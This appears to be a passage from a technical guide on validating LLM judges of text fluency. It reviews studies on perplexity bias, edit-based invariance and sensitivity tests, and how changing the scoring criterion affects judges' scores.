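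*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias between languages, found a modest role for perplexity. M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model trained as a judge, chose between right and wrong answers to exam questions. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. But the judge was assessing correctness, and perplexity could matter more in judgments of fluency.

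Judges can also misjudge grammar for reasons that have little to do with likelihood. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason about "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". Claude paraphrased both sentences, called the second clearer and chose it. The second is ungrammatical because "only" is in the wrong place to permit "ever". Scheinberg and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases hid this difference.

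### Where judges and language models make the same mistakes

The most direct recent evidence on judgments of naturalness comes from *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026). These benchmarks test grammar with pairs of sentences, one of which is marked as acceptable, and someone must check that native speakers prefer that sentence. The study examined what happens when an LLM does the checking. It used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 crowd workers, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers.

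Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked every pair in two ways. They chose the better sentence, and they separately rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for how acceptable it was as natural English or French. The second method closely resembles ordinary fluency scoring. With this method, a judge flagged a pair if it did not rate the intended sentence higher.

Tang and Qu then kept only the pairs on which most people preferred the intended sentence, so that every flag was a disagreement with the human majority. They ran ten open language models on these pairs and counted a model as correct if it gave the intended sentence the higher probability. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the pairs Gemini accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). Accuracy was also lower on flagged pairs for every combination of language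 model and checking method. When these judges disagreed with most people, they tended to favor the more probable sentence.

One French pair describes a painter's use of oil, acrylic and watercolour, which one version calls "matériaux" and the other "médiums". Eleven of the twelve speakers preferred the "matériaux" version. All three judges flagged the pair under both methods, and eight of the ten language models gave the "médiums" version the higher probability.

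Some pairs may be difficult for everyone, so Tang and Qu made the same comparison with human judgments. Pairs on which one person disagreed with the majority of the other raters were 13.7 points harder for the language models. For a majority vote of three people, the gap was 21.7 points. In this comparison, the gap for the judges' ratings was 18.9 to 22.2 points, which is larger than for one person but similar to the three-person panel. When the judges chose between the two sentences directly, the gap rose to 27.5 to 30.4 points. The case for a bias specific to LLMs is therefore stronger for direct choices than for ratings.

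In a replication on Dutch pairs, Tang and Qu fixed every prompt and criterion in advance and also found a gap for Gemini's ratings, this time of 13.4 points. But they found weaker evidence that the pairs judges flagged were harder than the pairs one person flagged. The difference was clear for only one of the seven validators, counting the panel of all three models as one validator.

The judges' high overall agreement with people hid the problem. On the English pairs, their direct choices matched the majority of the remaining raters 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer most people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Deleting the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged also made the tests easier, raising the language models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number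 at random. In French, it removed 426 pairs, but people had rejected the intended answer in only 85 of them.

Tang and Qu suggest that the judges and the language models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but their study shows only that the errors coincide. They did not measure the likelihoods that the judges themselves assign to text, and the ten language models were small, with at most nine billion parameters.

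### Choosing texts that separate fluency from likelihood

Language models hold information about grammar that likelihood cannot account for. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one experiment, they took the grammatical training sentences from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that had learned only to detect probability would then have labelled new grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, and vice versa. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any of the 25 models. The models were not given a judging task, so the result does not show that a judge uses this information when it gives a score.

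An evaluator can use the same selection to test the judge. From a collection with human fluency ratings, the evaluator can take the least probable of the highly rated sentences and the most probable of the poorly rated ones, matching the two groups for length. A judge that applies the fluency criterion will give the highly rated sentences higher scores, while a judge that follows likelihood will give the poorly rated ones higher scores. Each sentence needs several human ratings, because searching for unusual combinations of rating and probability also turns up sentences that a rater misjudged. If the judge's own likelihoods are unavailable, as they are for most commercial models, the evaluator can use likelihoods from two or three open models instead, and should keep only the sentences that all of them place in the same group.

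## Editing the text to see what moves the score

Existing collections may contain few sentences that are fluent but improbable, or few texts that are longer without being better. An evaluator can create such examples by changing one thing in a text, then have the judge score both versions. The topic and most of the wording stay the same, so a difference in score has fewer possible causes than a correlation across a whole collection.

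### Invariance and sensitivity

The test needs edits that preserve the judged quality and edits that change it. Chen and colleagues define invariance, S, as the share of quality-preserving edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged. Sensitivity, R, is the share of quality-changing edits that alter it. If J(x) is the verdict on a text and J(Tx) the verdict after edit T, then

$$S = \Pr\left[J(x) = J(Tx)\right] \text{ over quality-preserving edits}$$

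$$R = \Pr\left[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\right] \text{ over quality-changing edits}$$

Suppose an evaluator makes 40 edits that don't affect fluency and 40 that damage it. If a judge keeps its verdict after 36 of the harmless edits and changes it after 24 of the damaging ones, then S = 36/40 = 0.90 and R = 24/40 = 0.60.

Neither S nor R is enough alone, because a judge that gives every text a 4 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging them doesn't help, because both of these useless judges average 0.5, as does one that changes its verdict at random half the time.

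This definition of R also gives credit to a judge that *raises* its fluency score after an edit adds errors. A fluency test should therefore count only score changes in the expected direction.

### Comparing judges at the same invariance

Most fluency judges return a graded score, so the evaluator has to decide how large a change in score counts as a changed verdict. This threshold affects both S and R. In this invented example, two judges score the same 80 edits, and the evaluator counts a verdict as changed if the score moves by at least a set margin.

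| Margin | Judge A: S | Judge A: R | Judge B: S | Judge B: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1 point | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

B is the better judge. When the evaluator sets each judge's margin so that S is 0.95, B detects 75% of the damage and A detects 50%. A looks more sensitive than B when both have the same margin, but at a margin of 0.25 it also reacts to 30% of the harmless edits.

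Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at the same level of invariance. They ask every judge for a graded score and apply the cut-off themselves, which works even for commercial models that output only their answers.

### Why people have to classify the edits

If a language model decides which edits damage a text, it may miss the same damage the judge misses. The model then labels a damaging edit harmless, the judge doesn't change its score, and the test counts the unchanged score as correct.

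To avoid this, Chen and colleagues used one family of models to write the edits, a second to check them and a third to judge, and had people decide what effect each edit had. Their criterion was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Three annotators compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which was the original, and a type of edit stayed in the test only if they agreed on at least 75% of its pairs.

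The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits intended to make a claim too strong, but only 96 of the 190 intended to leave the claim unchanged. Most of the unconfirmed edits were of the two types that made sentences longer. In an early batch, the model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which added claims that were not in the evidence. A filter removed most of those phrases, but one annotator still thought that a more precise description changed the claim, while the other two seldom did. Chen and colleagues dropped both types, so their value of S does not measure any effect of length.

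*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages a good text by rule and assumes, without a human check, that the original is better. Its five edits cut off the last sentences, reorder sentences, alter numbers, remove names and append repeated sentences. The assumption is reasonable for overall quality, but under SummEval's definition of fluency only removing names would regularly do damage, because the other four edits leave nearly every individual sentence well formed. Similarly, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes an edit that reverses a text's meaning and is meant to flip the verdict, but a fluency judge should give the reversed text the same score.

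### Eighteen kinds of damage and eleven criteria

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed experiment of this kind. They noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for SummEval's four criteria mostly correlated with one another more strongly than the experts' scores did. To find out why, they defined 11 criteria and designed 18 edits, each intended to make a text worse on some criteria without affecting the others. For example, a misspelling should lower grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not coherence or faithfulness to the source.

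They applied every edit to 1,000 texts (200 news summaries, 200 dialogue summaries, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables). Four of the edits, such as swapping words or deleting a sentence, followed simple rules. GPT-4 made the other 14, using instructions and ten examples for each. It had also written or improved all the original texts except the dialogue summaries, so that the texts would have few faults before editing.

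The main judge, GPT-3.5, received the source and the text, wrote a short analysis, and gave a score from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues averaged ten of these scores. The originals scored around 5 on every criterion, so scores could fall by at most about 4 points. The table shows the average fall for some of the edits when the prompt used the most detailed definitions.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
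|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt words | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Words swapped within sentences | 2.97 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Inverted word order | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Redundant phrases | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Statement that conflicts with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Wrong person or thing | 1.97 | 1.91 | 2.91 |
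| Added negation | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

GPT-3.5 was clearly sensitive to broken sentences, and it distinguished fluency from coherence to some extent. Misspellings lowered a text's fluency score by almost three times as many points as its coherence score. But they lowered the coherence score nearly eight times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order did, although sentence order is central to coherence and spelling is not part of its definition.

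Adding factual errors to summaries lowered their fluency scores by 2.80 points on average, more than wrong verb forms did, even though the new sentences were well formed. For example, one original summary said that, according to Brian, other tablet brands were better than Apple. The edited version said that Apple was the best brand and that Josh should avoid Samsung "at all costs". The drop in scores is another reason to leave the source out of a fluency prompt, because without it the judge can't detect most factual errors.

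GPT-3.5 largely ignored redundancy, even though the definition of fluency asked for non-repetitive sentences. The human annotators overlooked it too, so this is not a clear failure. The redundancy was also mild, as in "cheaper at a lower price", so the result does not show how GPT-3.5 would treat blatant repetition such as "camera camera camera".

At least one apparent failure may come from how the prompt defined fluency. Rewriting sentences with more clauses lowered GPT-3.5's fluency score by 0.66 points. Hu and colleagues classed this edit as harmless to fluency, and their annotators agreed. But the detailed definition in the prompt lists "complex syntactic structures" among the problems to consider, so GPT-3.5 may have followed its instructions.

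The 40 annotators compared each edited text with its original under a given definition. They made 23,040 judgments, but on edits of only four source texts, one from each data set. With the detailed definitions, the pooled judgments matched Hu and colleagues' expectations for 187 of the 198 combinations of an edit and a criterion. The number falls to 174 if each text's votes are settled separately first. These results support the design of the edits, but they can't show that GPT-4 made them properly on the other 996 texts.

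GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the data, was more sensitive than GPT-3.5 to the intended damage. An added negation lowered its overall quality score by 1.93 points, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5, and a deleted sentence lowered it by 0.77, compared with 0.10. But GPT-4 was worse at keeping its scores for unrelated criteria unchanged, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Its fluency scores on SummEval still correlated better with the experts' (0.62, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5), so choosing a judge by agreement alone would favor GPT-4 and miss that it mixed the criteria more. Prometheus, a smaller open model trained as a judge, did worst both on edits that should change a score and on edits that should not.

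### Newer judges

The GPT models in that experiment date from November 2023, so its numbers should not be applied to current judges. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the experiment on recent models, though it does not compare scores across criteria. Its software proposes edits tailored to a given judge, has one model write them and another check them, and then reruns the judge. It also scores the unedited texts several times to show how often the verdict changes by chance.

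In one of their tests, judges scored conversations from 1 to 10. The figures below are for edits written by the model Kimi K3.

| Judge | Verdict changed on rescoring | Verdict changed after a harmless edit | Score fell after a damaging edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |

Gemma, the smallest model, was the steadiest and the least sensitive. More than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's changes after harmless edits could be chance, compared with about a third of DeepSeek's, so the comparison with rescoring matters most for Luna. The harmless edits also included changes to the prompt and the rubric, so the third column doesn't measure only reactions to the text.

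The last column is less impressive than it looks because the DeepSeek run should have used the same margin for both kinds of edit, but didn't. Hassell and colleagues ignored changes of up to one point after a harmless edit but counted any fall after a damaging one. Under those rules, a judge whose scores moved up or down at random by less than a point would have perfect invariance and also detect about half of the damage.

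Sensitivity also depends on which model writes the edits. When Qwen 3.8 Max replaced Kimi K3 as the writer, the rate of changes after harmless edits shifted by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but detection of damage shifted by 7.5. On a set of mathematics answers, DeepSeek detected 48.6% of the damage written by Qwen and 67.6% of the damage written by Kimi. R therefore depends on the edits as well as the judge, so evaluators can't compare values from studies that used different edits.

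Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how sensitive judges are to human-checked edits. They tested seven judges in four domains, but on overclaiming rather than fluency. Some edits broadened a claim, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it more confident, for example by removing "may" or adding "substantially". At a minimum invariance of 0.90, four of the judges scored as follows.

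| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average of all seven | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of harmless edits and 32% of edits that people recognised as overclaiming. They were therefore responding to the criterion, but they missed about two-thirds of the violations. Even Claude Haiku, the most sensitive, missed 44%.

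The matching was approximate because some judges used so few distinct scores that Chen and colleagues had few cut-offs to choose from. Llama's cut-off gave it an S of 0.979, and a looser one might have raised its R. The approximate matching can't explain the gap between Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, whose values of S are almost equal. All seven judges were fairly small or inexpensive models, so the most capable models might do better.

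A fluency judge could be far more sensitive than this, since an agreement error is easier to identify than a missing "may". But the study shows why a single value of R can mislead. Within one criterion, the judges detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. A fluency judge might detect nearly all agreement errors and hardly any unidiomatic phrases, so evaluators should report R for each type of edit.

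### Edits that should not matter

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a system that scores short written answers about situations at work or in a course of study. GPT-5 models check each answer for relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to resolve a disagreement, and a regression trained on human ratings converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. Writing quality was not part of the criterion. Many people count spelling as part of fluency, but it is irrelevant to whether a student handles conflict well.

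The researchers edited 545 answers that averaged 54 words, and reported the effects as Cohen's d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Edit | Average score | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
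| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 | −0.70 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the average score. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score slightly, but in an earlier study the same edit raised the scores given by an older kind of automatic scorer by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The stock phrase raised the average score a little, though its promise to be respectful is arguably relevant to the criterion.

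GPT-3.5's coherence scores fell by more than a point after a few misspellings, whereas Walsh and Ivan's system tolerated random changes to almost a third of the characters, which leave a sentence barely legible. An LLM-based scorer can therefore ignore spelling when the criterion excludes it. But this system was built to find specific behaviours and then trained on 26,571 human-rated answers, so the result may not carry over to a model that scores answers from only a definition. The figures are also averages, so they would not reveal a problem if some answers gained points and others lost as many.

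*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counted individual changes in verdicts instead. Its judges read 3,822 responses about two people and decided whether each response favoured one of them or neither. At a realistic level of typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation, GPT-5.4 changed 1.7% to 2.1% of its verdicts, depending on the kind of noise, and Llama-3.1-8B changed 4.3% to 12.3%. Verdicts went from neutral to one-sided far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. The study was about social bias, but the direction of changes matters for fluency scores too. Two judges can have the same S even if one's scores change at random and the other's always move the same way, but only random changes tend to cancel out in an average.

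*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) tested how an LLM judge scores fluency in spoken English. It used 130 recordings of learners, each rated for fluency by about 80 trained people. Fluency in speech depends heavily on pauses, which an ordinary transcript leaves out. Uehara gave the judge, DeepSeek-chat, the same words with the pauses described in three ways, and compared its scores with the human ratings.

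| How the prompt described pauses | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Overall statistics, such as the share of time spent silent | 0.774 |
| The length of each pause at its place in the transcript | 0.705 |
| The same, with instructions to give more weight to pauses within clauses | 0.687 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and Uehara concludes that the way pauses are encoded doesn't change the judge's fluency scores. But the experiment measured how well the judge's scores correlated with people's, and individual scores could have changed a good deal while that correlation stayed about the same. With 130 speeches, the experiment also couldn't rule out differences in correlation smaller than about 0.10 to 0.15.

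The result also doesn't show whether the judge used the pauses. All three prompts described them, and a judge that scored only the words would also have been unaffected by the encoding. The pauses did contain useful information, since a score computed from timing and speech-recognition confidence, with no language model, reached a correlation of 0.764. An evaluator could test whether the judge uses this information by lengthening the pauses in a transcript while keeping the words and the encoding the same. If it does, the fluency score should fall.

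### A small test set for fluency

An evaluator can build a useful test from six edits. The example here uses the definition of fluency suggested earlier for news summaries, which is the share of sentences that an adult reader of British newspapers would accept without correction. The original text is: "The council approved a new bridge on Monday. Engineers expect work to begin in March. Residents hope the bridge will ease heavy traffic in the town centre."

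| Edit | Example | Expected fluency score | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreement error | "Engineers expects work to begin" | Falls | The judge misses basic grammar, or its scale is too coarse |
| A fault in every sentence | "approved new bridge", "Engineers expects", "Residents hopes" | Falls further than for one error | The judge notices errors but does not measure how common they are |
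| Unidiomatic phrase | "strong traffic" | Falls | The judge applies rules of grammar but misses ordinary usage |
| Unexpected but correct word | "Beekeepers expect work to begin" | Stays the same | The score follows likelihood or plausibility |
| Wrong fact | "in October", when the article says March | Stays the same | Factual consistency affects the fluency score |
| Longer sentences | "a new bridge over the river on Monday afternoon" | Stays the same | The score depends on length |

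The judge's prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) suggests further edits. Under its definition of fluency, adding stray symbols or corrupted markup should lower the score, but adding false claims, a casual tone or deliberate formatting should not. A different definition would change these expected results.

Forty original texts would give 240 edited versions. If a judge passes 38 of the 40 versions for one type of edit, the 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from about 83% to 99%. This sample is large enough to distinguish a judge that nearly always passes from one that passes half the time, but not to distinguish a 90% pass rate from a 95% one.

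About half of the original texts should already contain a fault, because a perfect text with a score of 5 can't gain points, and a judge that rewards length would appear unaffected by the longer version. The length edit should add words to existing sentences instead of adding new ones, because an extra correct sentence in a faulty text would raise the share of acceptable sentences and ought to raise the score.

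Copy editors should compare the versions without knowing which is the original, and the evaluator should discard any edit that doesn't have the intended effect. The judge should then score each version in a separate request, so it can't compare them. Scoring the originals twice shows how much the scores vary by chance. The evaluator can use that variation and the harmless edits to choose a margin that gives an S of about 0.95, then apply the same margin to the damaging edits.

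If the judge misses the agreement error, the first thing to check is whether rounding hid a small fall in the score. A judge that detects agreement errors but not unnatural phrasing such as "strong traffic" may still agree fairly well with human ratings, as the judges of Bashkir did on grammar, but it isn't suitable for texts whose main fault is such phrasing.

The "beekeepers" edit is a fair test only if it makes the text about as improbable as the agreement error does, which researchers can check with an open model's likelihoods. If both edits then lower the score by the same amount, there is no evidence that the judge distinguishes errors from improbable wording. If only the agreement error lowers it, likelihood alone can't explain the scores.

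The judge can normally detect the wrong fact only if the prompt includes the article. If the wrong fact lowers the fluency score, the evaluator should rerun the test without the article. If the score no longer drops, leaving the article out solves the problem. If it still drops, the new fact may conflict with something else in the summary or with what the model learned in training, and the evaluator should try a different fact before concluding that the judge is at fault.

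## Changing the criterion while the text stays the same

Editing a text can show which faults lower its score, but not whether the definition in the prompt affects the score. A judge that scored the correctness of sentences whatever the prompt asked for would still lower the score for an agreement error in a fluency test. To detect such a judge, an evaluator can keep the text fixed and change the criterion. If the score reflects the criterion, it should change in a way the evaluator can predict.

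| Change to the prompt | What should happen to the fluency scores |
|---|---|
| A longer or shorter definition of the same quality | Very little, if the short version already conveys the quality |
| Only the word "fluency" | They move towards whatever the judge normally takes fluency to mean |
| No criterion at all | They become scores for general quality |
| A reversed criterion, with a 5 for the most broken sentences | The ranking turns upside down |

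A judge that scores texts identically under a one-line and a ten-line definition may have ignored both, or it may have fully understood the short one. If the criterion is reversed, so that the worst text should get the top score, a judge that gives the same scores as before has ignored the criterion. On a scale from 1 to 5, a perfectly reversed score is 6 minus the original, so a 4.6 should become a 1.4. But reversed scoring is an odd task that people might also get wrong, so a failure may only show confusion about the scale.

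Changing a single detail of the definition avoids that problem. For example, Haldar and colleagues' rubric allowed a score of 5 only for text with no formatting problems. An evaluator could delete that requirement and have the judge score SummEval's lower-case summaries again. If the judge follows the rubric, their scores should rise, while the scores of properly capitalised copies should stay the same.

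### Longer, shorter and missing definitions

Hu and colleagues damaged texts in 18 ways and had GPT-3.5 score them under five descriptions of each criterion. Under the shortest description of fluency, GPT-3.5 had only to judge whether the text was fluent. Other descriptions required sentences to be correct and well written, or also to avoid repetition and follow common usage. The most detailed descriptions listed typical faults or described each score level.

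GPT-3.5's scores under the five descriptions were closely correlated. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model relied mainly on the criterion's name and the meaning it had learned for that name in training. This is plausible, but the five descriptions were all meant to convey the same quality, so a judge that followed the full descriptions could also have produced similar scores.

The human annotators did respond to the extra detail. Their pooled judgments of the edits matched the researchers' expectations in 187 of 198 cases when they had the most detailed definitions, compared with 152 when they had only the term. They also agreed with one another more when they had the details. However, they had little experience evaluating machine-written text, so they probably needed the definitions more than experts would.

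More detailed descriptions of the criteria also made some difference to GPT-3.5's scores. Its scores for different criteria were less alike than with short descriptions, and they dropped more when the text was damaged in a way that was relevant to the criterion. But the added detail didn't reliably stop scores from falling after irrelevant damage.

Hu and colleagues then gave the judge only the criterion's name, only its definition, the single word "Aspect", or no criterion at all. Scores still fell when texts had grammatical errors or contradicted the source. That is sensible when no criterion is given, since both faults make a text worse overall, but the same faults had also lowered scores on unrelated criteria. Hu and colleagues infer that the judge lowers scores for these faults by default, and that a criterion adds to this default without replacing it. This would explain why false statements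 lowered fluency scores so much.

They tried four repairs:

- telling the judge to use only the given criterion
- having it list the relevant errors and their severity before scoring
- having it check its evaluation against the criterion and then revise it
- adding the definitions of other criteria as background

The explicit instruction brought slight and unstable improvements. The other repairs helped to varying degrees, but none had a large effect in general.

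Murugadoss and colleagues, whose perplexity comparison appeared earlier, also measured what each part of the prompt contributed. One prompt asked the judge only to rate the response's quality, another named the criterion, and a third added the criterion's definition and a description of every score. The table gives the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings, averaged across judges.

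| Human ratings | "Quality" only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of news summaries (SummEval) | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| All four SummEval criteria | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Replies in conversations | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Steps in reasoning problems | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| Stories (*TheNextChapter* data set) | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |

For fluency, a prompt that never mentioned fluency did as well as one with the full rubric. The rubric helped more with stories, where the criteria were less standard. Hu and colleagues also found that definitions mattered more for uncommon terms such as "non-hallucination". The rubric's effect also depended on the model. Across all criteria, replacing the criterion's name with the full rubric raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.294 to 0.352. The same change barely affected GPT-4 Turbo's, which went from 0.468 to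 0.469, and lowered Phi-3's from 0.367 to 0.334.

As with the descriptions of pauses in Uehara's experiment, two sets of scores can correlate equally with the ratings and still differ. If each set correlates with the ratings at 0.31, the correlation between the sets could be anything from −0.81 to 1. Comparing the two sets text by text would show whether a definition changed the scores.

### Reversed criteria

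Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criterion in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which clinicians wrote specific criteria, such as naming a suitable drug and its correct starting dose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a chatbot's answer met one criterion.

In one experiment, the answers in 1,000 conversations stayed the same while another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite. The judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases when the answers came from Gemma and in 32.2% when they came from Llama. In another experiment, the criterion stayed the same and Mistral wrote one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge's verdicts differed as they should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

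The judge was therefore poor at detecting changes in the answer as well as changes in the criterion. It may have been too weak for medical questions, in which case the low reversal rates are little evidence of how a capable judge uses its instructions.

The reversals may also have been faulty, even though the researchers checked pairs by hand. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to advise seeing a doctor. Its exact negation requires only that the answer not advise this, so every answer meets one of the two. But if the rewritten criterion requires the answer to advise *against* seeing a doctor, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both versions. A perfect judge would give that answer the same verdict twice, and the experiment would count this as an error.

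Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. After adjustment for the unequal numbers of passes and failures, the classifiers did better than chance and scored above 0.8 in some cases. The researchers repeated the test on criteria for research questions and found a similar pattern.

This is weaker evidence against the judge than it may appear. Suppose half the criteria are easy, each met by 80% of answers, and half are hard, each met by 20%. A classifier that could tell the easy criteria from the hard ones would predict 80% of a perfect judge's verdicts without seeing any answers. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria's difficulty could explain the predictions, so they ran the reversal experiments. Those experiments avoid the problem because each comparison uses the same conversation,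 but they depend on the quality of Mistral's rewriting.

### Newer judges and a baseline for chance

As with edits to a text, some verdicts would have changed on a second run even if the criterion had stayed the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this with GPT-4.1, which is newer than the judges Hu and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions from Arena-Hard. The usual instructions ask for a general comparison that covers helpfulness, relevance, concision and errors. An alternative set made factual and technical accuracy the main criterion.

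Changing the criteria altered the outcome, a win for either model or a tie, on 26.9% of the questions. But repeating the usual setup without any changes altered 21.2%, and repeating the accuracy setup altered 19.3%. Yorke subtracts the average of the two:

$$\text{excess} = D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2} = 26.9 - \frac{21.2 + 19.3}{2} \approx 6.7$$

Here D is the percentage of outcomes that differ between two runs, and A and B are the two sets of instructions. The 95% interval for the excess is 4.4 to 9.1 points, so the instructions made a difference. The average score hardly moved because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

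Yorke had no human labels showing which verdicts should change, so there is no target for judging whether an excess of 6.7 points is small. More accurate answers are often also more helpful, so many verdicts should stay the same. The accuracy instructions also left out a request for the judge to write its own answer before comparing the others, which may account for part of the effect.

The output format had a much larger effect than the criteria. When the prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the excess was 28.2 points. Most of the changed outcomes became ties. An evaluator comparing two definitions should therefore keep the rest of the prompt identical.

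Choi and colleagues compared how seven newer judges rated replies in conversations when given short or detailed definitions of the criteria. Naturalness was the criterion closest to fluency. Its short definition was whether a person would naturally say the reply, and the detailed one added phrasing, tone and signs of robotic or translated language.

They made trivial changes to each prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and measured how consistently the judge used its scores across these versions. Their measure, C_V, is lower when the judge is more consistent, and they count values below 0.10 as acceptable. They also estimated marginal reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error. The table gives the naturalness results for six of the judges.

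| Judge | C_V, short | C_V, detailed | Reliability, short | Reliability, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The detailed definition made five of these six judges more consistent. Reliability rose substantially for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick but fell for Llama 4 Scout. The seventh judge, GPT-4o-mini, fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Across all the criteria, Choi and colleagues found only marginal gains in reliability.

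Fuller prompts can therefore affect newer judges' scores, mainly by making them less dependent on accidents of wording. But a judge can become more consistent without applying the added details. To check whether it applies them, the evaluator needs two definitions of the criterion that call for different scores on the same text.

### When a stored meaning is good enough

An experienced copy editor who rates fluency probably doesn't consult the definition for every text, and SummEval's experts seem to have ignored the part of their definition about capitalisation. An LLM judge that relies on a meaning of "fluency" from its training may be doing something similar. This is harmless as long as that meaning matches the definition in use.

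A judge fails when the user's definition departs from the usual one and its scores don't change accordingly. For example, Microsoft's prompt requires sophisticated vocabulary for a 5, but a judge applying the usual definition would still give a plain, correct sentence a 5. People adapt to such differences, at least partly. When Hu and colleagues tried definitions from published papers, a description that mixed fluency with grammaticality changed how annotators judged related edits. LLM judges' scores changed in a similar way, but less.

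Relying on a stored meaning also makes scores depend on which model is the judge. In an earlier experiment, Yorke kept the usual instructions and replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This changed 38.3% of the outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Changing the criteria added only 5.7 points by a comparable calculation. The two models also ran with different code and settings, so their understanding of the criteria may explain only part of the difference. Still, an evaluator who replaces a judge with a newer version should repeat the validation even if the prompt stays the same.

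Another way to try to teach a judge an unusual standard is to show it rated examples, as is common in training human raters. Examples had mixed effects on GPT-3.5, whose correlation with SummEval's expert fluency ratings was 0.41 without examples, 0.31 with one and 0.47 with five.

### Listing what the judge should ignore

A prompt can also list the features that should not affect the score. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* uses a fluency prompt, written for Claude Sonnet 4.6, that devotes much of its length to such exclusions. Besides the false claims and casual tone mentioned earlier, it excludes irrelevance, length, technical vocabulary and an abrupt ending. The prompt also separates minor faults from serious ones. Text with a few slips that a reader can pass over should usually get a 4, while a 3 requires problems that make the reader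 slow down or lose track of the meaning.

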